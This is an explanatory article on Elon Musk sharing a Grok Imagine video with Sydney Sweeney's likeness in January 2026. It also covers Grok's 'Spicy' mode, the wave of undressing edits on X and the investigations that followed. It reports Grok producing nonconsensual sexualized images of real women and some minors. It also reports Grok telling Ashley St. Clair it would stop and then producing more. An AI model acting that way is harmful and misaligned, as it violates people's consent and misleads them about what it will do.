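# Elon Musk's Grok Imagine video with Sydney Sweeney's likeness (January 2026)

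## Grok Imagine and Musk's posts about Sydney Sweeney in 2025

On 28 January 2026 Elon Musk shared a ten-second AI-generated video on X, the social network he owns, to advertise an update to Grok Imagine, the video generator made by his company xAI. The woman in the video looked like the American actress Sydney Sweeney. There is no sign that Sweeney had agreed to this, and the video's published prompt did not name her. Six weeks earlier Musk had posted a joke about her body, and ComingSoon's *Elon Musk Posts AI Sydney Sweeney Video Amid Comment Controversy* was among the articles that connected the joke to the video. By then Musk had been posting about Sweeney on and off for almost a year, and he had shared one Grok Imagine clip of her in November 2025.

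Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. In March 2023 he founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and two years later X became part of xAI. Musk therefore controlled both the video tool and the network where many people shared what they made with it. The company was still called xAI in January 2026. *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026) reported that it became SpaceXAI in July 2026, five months after merging with SpaceX. In October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) traced that change to President Donald Trump's call for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence".

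Sweeney, born in 1997, became widely known through the television dramas *Euphoria* and *The White Lotus*, earning an Emmy nomination for each. In the summer of 2025 she fronted a controversial advertising campaign for American Eagle jeans, and in December she starred in the thriller *The Housemaid*, which made about $400 million at the box office. Of Musk's posts about her, one responded to the jeans campaign and another to the film's premiere.

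### What Grok Imagine does

Grok Imagine makes still images and short videos with sound, and people use it in the Grok app or on X. To get a video, the user writes a prompt describing who or what is in the picture, how it moves and what anyone says. A prompt can be very short. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's new AI prompt gains attention online* (2025) reports that on 14 October 2025 Musk invited users to apply the prompt "add a girlfriend" to any video, and demonstrated the idea with an animated banana.

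The two basic ways to make a video from scratch are text-to-video and image-to-video. According to xAI's *Video Generation*, a guide for software developers, text-to-video takes a "prompt only", while image-to-video also takes an image, which it uses as the starting frame.

The difference between image-to-video and text-to-video matters when the subject is a real person, such as an actress. With image-to-video, a user can upload a photograph of her and have the tool animate it, so the prompt need not mention her. With text-to-video there is no photograph, so the model has to generate her face. It may do so because the prompt names her, because the prompt describes somebody like her, or for some less obvious reason. A viewer who sees only the finished clip usually can't tell which method its maker used.

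Later versions of the tool have somewhat blurred the distinction. In a November 2026 guide, xAI explained that its newer 1.5 model responds to a text-only request by generating a still first frame and then animating it, without giving the user the still. The guide does not cover how the January 2026 model worked, so the earlier clips may not have been made this way. xAI's *Video Overview*, from May 2026, describes an intermediate mode in which reference pictures influence who or what appears in a video without fixing its opening frame.

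A likeness is a depiction by which people can recognize a real person, whether or not anyone names that person. The term "deepfake" is narrower and covers only AI-made images, video or sound that realistically show a real person doing or saying something they did not. A photograph of an actress with a joke written across it uses her likeness but is not a deepfake, while a realistic AI video of her speaking a line she never spoke is both a likeness and a deepfake. *Elon Musk's Grok Will Soon Allow Users to Make AI Videos* (Burga, 2025) defines deepfakes more loosely, as digitally altered videos that can imitate someone's likeness and that people often publish without that person's consent. Consent is better treated as a separate question, because a deepfake is still a deepfake if its subject approves of it.

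### From six seconds to ten

xAI announced Grok Imagine at the end of July 2025. At that point, Burga reported, it made six-second clips with sound, could produce realistic videos of people and could animate still pictures. Mati Roy, an xAI employee, posted a thread of examples, among them a robot and an "alien tribal woman", and Musk shared it. Burga expected a release in October, but the tool reached paying subscribers in early August, complete with a "Spicy" mode for sexual content that Ticong (2025), in *From Taylor to Scarlett*, found under heavy criticism within days. ChannelNews' *Grok's 'Spicy Mode' Sparks Outrage After Generating Deepfake of Taylor Swift* put the maximum length at launch at fifteen seconds. That looks like a slip, since the one test clip in the same article ran for six.

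Version 0.9 followed in early October, shortly after OpenAI released Sora 2, a rival video generator. According to Sportskeeda's *"Not bad": Elon Musk reacts after clip of iconic Iron Man scene* (2025), the new version accepted a text prompt or an uploaded image and could generate a standard video in about five seconds. Free users got ten credits a day.

On about 21 January 2026, Musk reposted a user's message about an update that allowed longer clips, adding that Grok Imagine now made ten-second videos with "better video and much better audio". (Business Today's *Grok AI to now generate 10 second videos with better audio* (2026) reported this on the morning of the 22nd in India, which was still the evening of the 21st in California.) The user had praised the cleaner sound but noted that people could not yet choose a clip's length and that the full rollout was still to come. Other users called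 the update much needed, but many were uneasy and brought up deepfakes and the recent scandal over Grok's undressing of people in photographs.

By the end of the month, xAI had a version for software developers that let them set any video length from one to fifteen seconds, at resolutions of up to 720p, according to TestingCatalog's *xAI launches Grok Imagine API for text to video and editing tools* (2026).

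The four extra seconds give a clip room for dialogue. People speak roughly two and a half words a second, so a six-second clip fits about fifteen words, in practice one line from one character, while a ten-second clip fits about twenty-five, enough for a question and an answer. Musk shared a short exchange of this kind on 28 January.

### A meme and a pun, February to July 2025

Musk made his earlier posts about Sweeney without a video generator. On 12 February 2025 he posted a meme in which she looks up admiringly. Its caption was about watching Trump "slash federal programs" while comfortable knowing you are "not a member of the Parasite Class". Musk was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, so the joke was about his own work. He reposted the meme with a line of his own above it, according to MEAWW's *Fact Check* (2025).

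The response was angry and almost entirely about money. Critics accused Musk of calling people on federal assistance parasites while his own companies relied partly on government contracts and subsidies, which Atlanta Black Star's *'Beyond Disgusting': Elon Musk Faces Backlash After Mocking Federal Aid Recipients* (2025) put at $18 billion. More than a million users saw one hostile post quoted in MEAWW's *Elon Musk sparks outrage with Sydney Sweeney meme* (2025). Supporters replied that cuts to fraud and waste would eventually lower everyone's taxes.

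Few people in the argument discussed Sweeney. One user complained about the symbolism, asking whether the choice of a blonde woman was a coincidence. Nobody MEAWW quoted asked whether Sweeney minded having her face attached to a political opinion about federal spending. Captioned pictures of celebrities are as old as memes, and most readers seem to have taken this as another one.

In July 2025, American Eagle launched an ad campaign with the slogan "Sydney Sweeney has great jeans". In one ad, released on 23 July, Sweeney explained that parents pass genes down to their children, which often determines traits such as hair and eye color, and finished with "My jeans are blue." Some viewers heard a eugenic undertone in a blonde, blue-eyed white woman talking about good genes, and a few called the ad Nazi propaganda. Others thought it was just a pun. Vice President JD Vance mocked the critics on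 a podcast.

Tesla's X account also posted a video of a robot sitting on car seats, apparently to test whether dark denim stains them. The caption read, "Our seats robot also has great jeans." When somebody asked whether the robot was Sydney Sweeney, the account replied, "No, this is Seatney." Musk reposted the video and added, "Testing rubbing jeans on our seats." The replies reported in *Sydney Sweeney's controversial jeans ad prompts reaction from Elon Musk* (The Express Tribune, 31 July 2025) were good-humored, and two users suggested that Tesla should have hired Sweeney for the test.

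That mild reception fits the wider response on X. In *On X, support for American Eagle ads with Sydney Sweeney's 'good jeans'*, written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Tuquero (2025) collected English-language posts from 23 to 31 July that mentioned Sweeney by name, gave an opinion on the campaign and had more than 1,000 views. Fifty-eight posts defended the campaign or attacked its critics, with 87.1 million views in total, while only four criticized it, with 11 million. The count is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere, since much of the criticism was on TikTok, and the four critical posts averaged more views than the supportive ones. Still, Musk posted his joke to an audience on his own network that was already mostly on Sweeney's side.

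The joke used only Sweeney's name and slogan, with no real or artificial picture of her. In December, Sweeney told *People* magazine that the reaction to the campaign had surprised her and that her silence had "only widened the divide" (CFJC Today, *Celebrity Buzz with Sydney Sweeney, Meghan Markle, Keith Urban and Jennifer Lopez*, 2025).

### Iron Man and "You are so cringe"

By October Musk was using imitations of well-known films to promote Grok Imagine. On October 9 he reshared a clip by the X user @Prashant_1722 that remade a scene from the 2008 superhero film *Iron Man*, in which the arms manufacturer Tony Stark, played by Robert Downey Jr., demonstrates a missile in the desert. In the remake, a Musk lookalike plays Stark, and missiles marked "Grok" fly at competitors including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Sora. His speech, which partly follows Downey's, opens with Stark's question about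 whether it is better to be feared or respected, moves on to what makes a good AI model, and ends by presenting "Grok Imagine 0.9". Musk commented, "Not bad for Grok Imagine version 0.9 …"

The speech, which Sportskeeda quoted at length, is more than sixty words long. It would take about 25 seconds to say at a normal pace, so the maker presumably joined several generated clips.

As advertising, the clip is much like the one Musk shared in January. In both cases, a user made the video, Musk shared it with a short comment about the version, and the character on screen announces the product by name. But the recognizable person in the *Iron Man* remake was Musk himself, and by sharing it he showed that he didn't object, though this doesn't tell us what Downey or the studio thought of the borrowed scene. The clip perhaps passed as a display of technical skill because nobody had to wonder about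 consent to the likeness.

Musk posted two short Grok Imagine clips early on Saturday 8 November 2025, the weekend after Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for him worth up to $1 trillion. The first, posted at 4:20 a.m. Eastern time, showed an animated woman on a rainy street saying, "I will always love you." Musk included the prompt, which said only that she smiles and says the line. The second, posted 24 minutes later, showed Sweeney's likeness saying, "You are so cringe." Mahavadi's *Grok Imagine Sparks Debate Over AI's Emotional Depth* described the delivery as "distinctly un-Sydney Sweeney-like". BitDegree's *Elon Musk Sparks Debate with AI Video Made by Grok Imagine* also found that the voice did not resemble hers. It dated the clips to 9 November, but that was a Sunday, and Musk posted them on Saturday.

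Unlike the February meme, which put words next to Sweeney's picture, this clip showed a moving image of her speaking. It therefore meets the definition of a deepfake, even though the voice would not have fooled anyone who knew hers. The joke seems to have been on Musk, since the most natural reading is that he is the one who is cringe. The clip was neither sexual nor obviously insulting to Sweeney, but Musk, who owned the tool, used a synthetic performance by her for a joke on his own account.

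Hardly anyone appears to have objected to the Sweeney clip at the time. Attention went instead to the clip of the woman in the rain, which users called "the most divorced post of all time" and "the saddest post in the history of this website". In a separate thread, the novelist Joyce Carol Oates wrote that Musk never seems to post about friends, nature, films or books, and Musk called her a liar. Mahavadi quoted no reaction to the Sweeney clip and did not say whether Musk had named Sweeney in a prompt or started from a photograph. The clip therefore shows that Grok Imagine could produce a recognizable Sweeney in November 2025, but not what input that required.

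### The December post

On 15 December 2025, Sweeney attended the Los Angeles premiere of *The Housemaid* in a white gown with a plunging neckline, and *Variety* posted a video of her on the red carpet. Musk replied to the video the next day with the words "Can't be easy" and a two-part image. One part showed a woman with very large breasts under the heading "What it looks like", and the other showed a strained spine to convey how it feels.

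Accounts of the image vary slightly. Complex's *Elon Musk Comments on Sydney Sweeney's Bust Size* (2025) described two women, while TVOvermind's *Elon Musk's "Weird" Comment About Sydney Sweeney's Chest Sparks Online Frenzy* described two panels, with one woman and an X-ray. The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk draws criticism over remarks about Sydney Sweeney after film premiere* (2025) called the meme AI-generated, as did Cooper (2025), in harsher terms, in *People shocked as Elon Musk makes strange comment about Sydney Sweeney's boobs*. None of the four identified the woman in the picture as Sweeney. The post was about her because it appeared directly under a video of her at work.

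Much of the criticism was that Musk had no business commenting on Sweeney's body. Kraayvanger's *Elon Musk under fire for 'weird' comments about Sydney Sweeney's breasts* quoted one user who wrote, "Man focus on going to Mars and leave women alone." Others called him a pervert or complained that he was thirty years older than Sweeney. (He was 54 and she was 28, a gap of 26 years.) Other users mocked him, asking whether he had a rocket to build or guessing that he had forgotten he was on his main account. According to TVOvermind, several accused him of reducing a professional moment to a juvenile joke.

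Complex called the reactions to the post mixed, and many people joked along. One wrote, "Every man thinks the same thing." Another said that a former girlfriend with a similar figure had always had back problems, and recommended weight training. This was about as close as anyone came to defending the post, on the grounds that the meme's claim is true. Cooper cited the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, as saying that disproportionately large breasts can cause back, neck and shoulder pain.

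This defense is weak because the critics objected to Musk saying this about Sweeney, not to the medical claim. Sweeney had not complained of back pain. The Express Tribune noted that earlier that month, in a lie-detector interview for *Vanity Fair*, she had said that she had never had cosmetic surgery and that the constant speculation about her appearance was frustrating. Jokes about her chest were hardly new, though, and Complex pointed out that a 2024 episode of *Saturday Night Live* had included some. A reader could fairly conclude that Musk's post was ordinary internet humor and that Sweeney had good reason to be tired of such jokes.

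Some of the people who mocked Musk did so by sharing an AI-generated clip in which Sweeney sprints away from the premiere and turns a cartwheel on a rooftop. The clip was more or less sympathetic to her, but it was also a synthetic video of her, and it circulated alongside complaints that Musk was treating her as material for a joke.

Musk did not address the criticism directly but continued to comment on Sweeney, who had not responded when Kraayvanger wrote. He told five other men on a video call that if they thought Sweeney's breasts were great, they should see his. Two days after the reply to *Variety*, in an exchange about gaming, he posted another meme of her with a caption about "a contest for most double-stacked equipment".

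## How Grok handled images of real people before the post

### "Spicy" mode and the Taylor Swift test

When xAI released Grok Imagine in August 2025, users of its iPhone app typed a prompt to get a set of still pictures, then picked one and animated it with a preset: "Custom", "Normal", "Fun" or "Spicy". "Spicy" was for sexually suggestive clips, and journalists tried it on pictures of celebrities within days of the release.

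In The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), a reporter describes typing "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" on their first attempt with the tool. The prompt didn't mention undressing. The app returned more than 30 pictures, several of which already showed Swift in revealing clothes. The reporter chose one of her in a skirt and halter top and applied the "Spicy" setting. The resulting video showed her taking off her clothes and dancing topless in front of a crowd. The likeness was imperfect but recognizable.

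The tool had some filters. Direct requests for nude pictures, of Swift or of people in general, produced blank squares. "Spicy" did not always lead to nudity, and with pictures of children it added only ordinary movement. According to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025), TechCrunch also could not get the tool to show a pregnant Donald Trump, though it was unclear which safeguards xAI had built in. The safeguards did not prevent nude or suggestive clips of Swift or, as Ticong reported, of the actor Timothée Chalamet.

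The reporter gave Grok Imagine Swift's name but no photograph, so the tool could already generate a famous woman's face from text in its first week. The November clip of Sweeney may also have started from her name rather than a photograph.

### Undressing requests on X

Grok also has a public account on X. A user can reply to someone's photograph, tag the account and ask for a change, and the account posts the edited picture publicly. From late December 2025, users flooded it with requests to undress women and sometimes children, or to show them in bikinis and sexual poses.

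Programs that undress people in photographs had existed for years. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), they were mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels and typically took some effort or money, whereas users on X only had to post a short reply. Reuters reported the case of Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, who on New Year's Eve posted a picture of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw users asking Grok to put her in a bikini and assumed it wouldn't work. Grok produced the images, and when she protested, other users asked for more explicit versions. She described feeling "shame for a body that is not even mine".

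Most people who tagged Grok did so under somebody else's post. *Grok Unleashed*, a report by Bouchaud (2026) for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, analyzed 50,000 posts that mentioned the account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. The figures include posts that were only questions for the chatbot, but at least a quarter of the posts were image requests.

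Musk helped publicize the feature. On 31 December he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them. The whole fourteenfold rise can't be attributed to Musk, since requests had been multiplying throughout December.

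On 2 January Musk was still answering bikini edits of famous people with laughing emojis. The next day, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), he warned users that making illegal content with Grok would bring the same consequences as uploading it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Reuters that his group and others had warned in August that xAI's image generator was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized". xAI answered press questions about the images with "Legacy Media Lies."

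### Five counts of the images

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) also published numbers in January. Oh's figures appeared in The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). CCDH is a nonprofit that Musk had sued in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending. CCDH and the *New York Times* team of Conger and colleagues both released their totals on 22 January.

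| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, in 20,000 images | 53% of images |
| Reuters | Ten minutes on 2 January | Requests to put people in bikinis | 102 requests, 21 fully met and 7 partly |
| Oh, in The Star | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |
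| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH, in Conger and colleagues | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of men, women or children | About 3 million |

Bouchaud collected the images without filtering for content, had one of Google's Gemini models label them, and checked 100 by hand. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Bouchaud reviewed these and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, most often Trump, Musk and famous footballers, but Conger and colleagues did find actresses and musicians among the women whose pictures Grok had altered.

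Reuters's count is by far the smallest because it covered only one kind of request over ten minutes. Grok fully or partly fulfilled 28 of those requests, or fewer than 170 an hour, about a fortieth of Oh's rate. The rate may have grown between 2 and 5 January, which would explain some of the gap. Reuters said it could not determine the full scale, and most of the requests it saw had disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

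Oh's figure is harder to reconcile with the later totals. Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized, which implies a total output of around 7,900 images an hour, while the data behind the *Times* estimate imply an average of more than 20,000. Oh may have sampled an unusually quiet day, but it is more likely that the two collections did not capture the same posts. Even so, Grok's rate in Oh's data was far higher than that of the five other leading sources of sexualized images, which averaged 79 an hour.

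The two totals of 22 January are based on nearly the same number of images and differ mainly in what was counted as sexualized. The *Times* ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and another to find sexual content, and its reporters checked a selection. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images, included men and children, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, so a fairly innocent beach picture could qualify. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 12,995 sexualized images in the sample and scaled that figure up to all 4.6 million images.

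CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualized images of children. It based this on 101 images in its sample, so sampling error alone would allow anything from about 19,000 to 28,000. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted that CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photographs. CCDH therefore could not separate images made without consent from the rest of the 3 million, and some users, like Musk, were making pictures of themselves. Even if a large share were consensual, the rest would still far outnumber the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, had hosted at its peak.

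### The restrictions of January 2026

X first limited who could request images. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that as of Friday 9 January, the Grok account was telling users they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images, which had been free up to a daily limit. Conger and colleagues date the change to 8 January. The standalone Grok app still generated images for free.

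The change sharply reduced the number of images but did not restrict their content. According to AI Forensics, verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The group complained that X had made money from the restriction instead of removing the capability.

On 14 January, X's safety team said it had taken technical measures to stop the Grok account from allowing the "editing of images of real people in revealing ...", DW reported. The restriction applied to all users, including paying subscribers. X also said it was geoblocking some image generation, so what users could make depended on where they were. *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* quotes a post in which Musk said that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in R-rated films,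 with variations according to each country's laws.

There is decent evidence that Grok's image output on X changed. AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in fewer than 10% of the Grok account's images on 13 and 14 January, down from around half at the end of December. That sample was mostly or entirely from before the announcement, so xAI had probably started tightening its filters earlier, though the switch to paying users could also have changed the mix of requests. Conger and colleagues reported a week later that Grok was largely ignoring requests for bikinis but still producing images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. They also noted that the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private.

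On 26 January, CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* (2026) reported that Grok still produced the kind of image X had promised to stop. CBS submitted a photograph of one of its reporters, who had agreed to the test, and asked for versions in a transparent bikini. Both the free standalone app and the Grok tool for verified users on X produced them, and CBS found that the tool worked in Britain, the United States and the European Union. The app's result did not strictly break the promise, which covered only the Grok account on X. The result from X is stronger evidence of a broken promise, although CBS did not say whether it had used the public account or a private chat. A test with one reporter can't show how often the filter failed.

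The chatbot's reply to CBS included the line "I don't know who they are" and said that it treated such an edit as fictional. Chatbots' descriptions of their own filters are unreliable, so the system may not have worked this way. But a ban that covers only real people requires some way to tell them from imaginary ones, which is difficult when a picture has no name attached.

### Official inquiries and a lawsuit

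By 27 January, authorities in Britain, California and the European Union had opened inquiries. (France had begun one on 2 January, and Indonesia and Malaysia had gone further and blocked Grok.)

Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, opened its investigation of X on 12 January. It asked whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act, including duties to assess the risks before significantly changing its service, prevent people in the UK from seeing intimate images shared without consent, and remove illegal content quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom welcomed the 14 January announcement but kept the investigation open.

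The same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into whether the creation and spread of the images broke state law. He was investigating xAI, the company that made them, while Ofcom was examining X as a platform. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), he told xAI on 16 January to stop creating, or helping others create, sexually explicit material that showed people without their consent, and gave the company five days to report what it was doing.

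The European Commission followed on 26 January with an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It examined whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into its network, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). That wording is broad enough to cover non-sexual images, but a spokesperson told CBS that the investigation excluded the standalone app because the law covers only certain designated platforms.

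Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI on 15 January. According to PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, she alleged that the company was negligent and let users post explicit deepfakes of her even after she complained. She said Grok replied that it would stop producing the images, then produced more.

On 23 January a group of state attorneys general also wrote to xAI. Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026) puts their number at 35, and Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* (2026) puts it at 33. Maryland's statement referred to people losing control over "how their bodies and likenesses are portrayed", which would describe a clothed deepfake as well as a nude one. But the group asked for action on intimate images and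 child sexual abuse material.

### Did any rule cover a clothed likeness?

The January restrictions would not have stopped a video of a fully dressed actress speaking a line she had never said, because the 9 January limit concerned payment and the 14 January announcement concerned revealing clothing. Any rule against such a video had to come from xAI's general terms.

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) took effect on 2 January 2025 and seems to have still applied a year later. It told users to comply with the law and listed examples of what that ruled out. One was "Depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", the clause that The Verge had quoted against "Spicy" mode. Another was "Violating a person's privacy or their right to publicity". The right of publicity, which many US states recognize, lets people control the commercial use of their name, voice or likeness. A separate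 clause told users not to mislead anyone about "the nature and source of Outputs, including images".

The pornography clause clearly doesn't cover a video of a clothed actress. The clause on misleading people would apply to someone who passed the video off as real footage, but not to someone who posted it as a demonstration of Grok Imagine. The remaining clause covered publicity rights. xAI listed violating them as an example of breaking the law, so the clause forbade only what some law already forbade, and users would have had to work out the law to know whether a video was allowed.

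Unlike xAI's policy, OpenAI's policy at the time mentioned consent. As quoted in The Star, it prohibited using a person's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity", regardless of what the person was wearing.

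## The video of 28 January 2026 and the reaction to it

Musk shared the January clip on a Wednesday morning, two weeks after X announced its limits on revealing pictures of real people. His caption did not mention Sweeney and read, "Grok video is now 10 seconds and the audio is greatly improved."

The news in the caption was about a week old, but users were still waiting for the full rollout when Business Today reported Musk's first announcement. *Grok Imagine Upgraded 10-Second Videos with Advanced Audio* (Akbar, 2026), a story for the Indonesian news site Liputan6, reported that some people had received ten-second clips at random before the official announcement and that a wider release would follow within days. Musk probably posted again to mark that release.

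On the same day, xAI began selling software developers access to its video generator. The announcement, *Grok Imagine API* (2026), listed Grok Imagine first in a text-to-video ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with Google's Veo 3.1 Fast fourth and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro ninth. It covers price, speed and editing tools but does not mention real people's likenesses or consent.

### The spaceship scene

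The clip takes place aboard a spacecraft, with electronic beeps over a steady mechanical hum. "So let me get this straight," says the woman with Sweeney's face. "Grok videos are now 10 seconds, and the audio is greatly improved?" A man answers, "Yeah, pretty much… Do you like it?" ComingSoon's description ended there, but PinkNews' *Elon Musk announces new Grok horrors after child sexual images scandal* added that the woman nods and looks down the man's body.

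The joke is that two characters in what looks like an expensive science-fiction film are discussing a software update. The video also demonstrates the update, since the woman's eighteen-word question alone is too long for one of the old six-second clips. The closing glance turns "Do you like it?" into a mild innuendo, though none of the press accounts describes nudity.

Despite the improved audio, the character apparently did not sound like Sweeney. The British LGBTQ+ news site PinkNews wrote that it "sounds nothing like the real actress". We Got This Covered's *Elon Musk’s odd obsession with Sydney Sweeney just got even stranger* and Comic Sands' *Elon Musk Shares Bizarre AI Video Of Sydney Sweeney* stated that Musk had used her voice as well as her face, but neither described how the character sounded. Both writers may have assumed that a character with her face would also have her voice.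 PinkNews is more credible here because it compared the two voices. Mahavadi had noticed the same mismatch in the November 2025 clip.

We Got This Covered identified the man in the clip as Regé-Jean Page, the British actor who played the Duke of Hastings in *Bridgerton*. No other account of the clip identified him, and We Got This Covered took at least part of its description from Unilad, a viral-news site, so it may have taken the identification from there too. If the identification is right, the clip used the likenesses of two actors, and nearly everyone who complained about Sweeney overlooked Page. It would also weaken the outlet's suggestion that Grok had picked Sweeney by copying Musk's focus on her, since that would not explain Page.

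### Patrascu's prompt

Alex Patrascu, whom PinkNews called an AI graphic designer, made the clip with Grok Imagine and posted it on X before Musk shared it. Patrascu also published the prompt, which did not include Sweeney's name. According to ComingSoon, which gave the fullest account of the prompt, it asked for a live-action look, handheld-camera movement, dramatic lighting and sound effects.

ComingSoon did not report how the prompt described the woman. The wording matters because a request for a blonde actress in her twenties with particular features could describe Sweeney fairly closely without naming her.

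It is also unclear whether Patrascu gave Grok Imagine a picture to start from. First Curiosity's *Elon Musk Reignites Sydney Sweeney Controversy With AI Lookalike Video* said the clip was made with the tool's text-to-video option, which would rule out a picture, but did not explain how it knew. Comic Sands called Grok Imagine as a whole "a text-to-video feature", although the tool also accepts images. Entertainment writers may use the term for any AI video that comes with a prompt.

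ComingSoon's report of the prompt is weak evidence that the clip was generated from text rather than from a picture. Someone animating a finished picture has less need to ask for a live-action look or dramatic lighting, since the picture already has them. But people often leave such phrases in out of habit, and a maker who publishes a prompt may not publish the picture used with it. Anyone with access to the tool could have run the published prompt several times without a picture to see whether Sweeney's face appeared, but none of the articles about the clip mentions such a test.

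### Views, and disagreements between the reports

We Got This Covered reported that the video had more than 48 million views. It credited Unilad for its description of the clip but gave no separate source for this number, which presumably came from X's view counter. X counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, and one person can account for several, so far fewer than 48 million people may have watched the whole clip. Even so, this one post by Musk, who has 230 million followers, got more than half as many views as all the posts that PolitiFact found defending Sweeney's jeans campaign in July 2025.

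The five articles about the clip disagree on several points or leave them out:

| Outlet | Maker of the clip | Voice | Man in the clip | December post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComingSoon | Alex Patrascu | No comparison | Unnamed AI character | Four-panel image |
| PinkNews | Alex Patrascu | Unlike Sweeney's | Unnamed AI character | Not mentioned |
| We Got This Covered | Not mentioned | Sweeney's | Regé-Jean Page | Meme |
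| Comic Sands | Another user, unnamed | Sweeney's | Not mentioned | AI video |
| First Curiosity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Joke, format not given |

Someone who read only We Got This Covered could easily have concluded that Musk made the video himself. Generating a video of an actress is more deliberate than sharing one that a user has posted, though Musk is still responsible for choosing to share it.

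Comic Sands was almost certainly wrong to describe the December post as an AI video about Sweeney's breasts, since Kraayvanger, The Express Tribune and ComingSoon described a still meme. Its writer may have confused the meme with the AI video of Sweeney that Musk shared in November. The mistake makes the January clip, which was about software, look like a repeat of a joke about Sweeney's body.

### Objections to the post

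The most basic complaint was that nobody had asked Sweeney. We Got This Covered stated in its headline that she "never approved" the video, but in its text only that there was "no sign" of permission. The evidence supports only the second statement. Still, xAI would have had every reason to mention it if a well-known actress had agreed to promote Grok Imagine, so it is very unlikely that she had.

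This complaint applies more strongly to Musk than to Patrascu. If Patrascu entered a general description and the model returned Sweeney's face, he had nobody to ask until the video existed. After that, viewers easily recognized her, and both men could have chosen not to publish it. Musk had posted about Sweeney at least five times in the previous year, so he almost certainly saw the resemblance.

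We Got This Covered also objected that the video served as free advertising for Grok. The character names the product and lists two of its new features, as a paid spokeswoman would. Sweeney does this kind of work for money, as she had for American Eagle. Her face could attract attention to the product even though few viewers would have taken an AI video captioned "Grok video" as her personal endorsement. Musk posted it on the day his company opened the video generator to paying developers.

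First Curiosity wrote that Musk's decision to amplify the video made it seem more like a provocation than a product demonstration, and that critics saw a trend running from the December post to this one. But Musk had another obvious reason to share the clip, which explicitly announced his update. He had also promoted the tool with users' videos before, such as the *Iron Man* remake. Sweeney's likeness may have added to the appeal, but his reported comments on the clip don't show how much.

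According to Comic Sands, the missing name led many users to wonder whether Musk had altered Grok's responses "again", presumably to make it favor Sweeney. Comic Sands offered no evidence for this.

PinkNews focused more on the timing. Two days earlier, the European Commission had opened its investigation of X, and CBS News had reported that Grok was still undressing people in photographs. On the day of Musk's post, Fortune (2026) published an article about Ashley St. Clair's lawsuit against xAI. St. Clair had told the magazine that one set of AI pictures showed her wearing nothing "except a piece of floss", with her toddler's backpack behind her, and that some of the images depicted her as a minor.

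Musk did not seem chastened. PinkNews reported that in the same week he had shared a screenshot of a beach scene from the trailer for the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*, edited with AI so that everybody wore traditional Islamic dress. "It's so hard to get the moderation just right," Musk wrote above it. The joke implies that the restrictions on Grok are prudish, but the women who had complained were objecting to the use of their own photographs.

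PinkNews went too far when its headline called the update one of Grok's "new horrors". Longer clips with clearer sound are not harmful in themselves, and the video broke none of the limits X had announced. Critics who found the demonstration "tone-deaf at best", as First Curiosity reported, were fairer, because Musk used a video with a real person's face to promote xAI's tools while the company was under investigation over what those tools did with pictures of real people.

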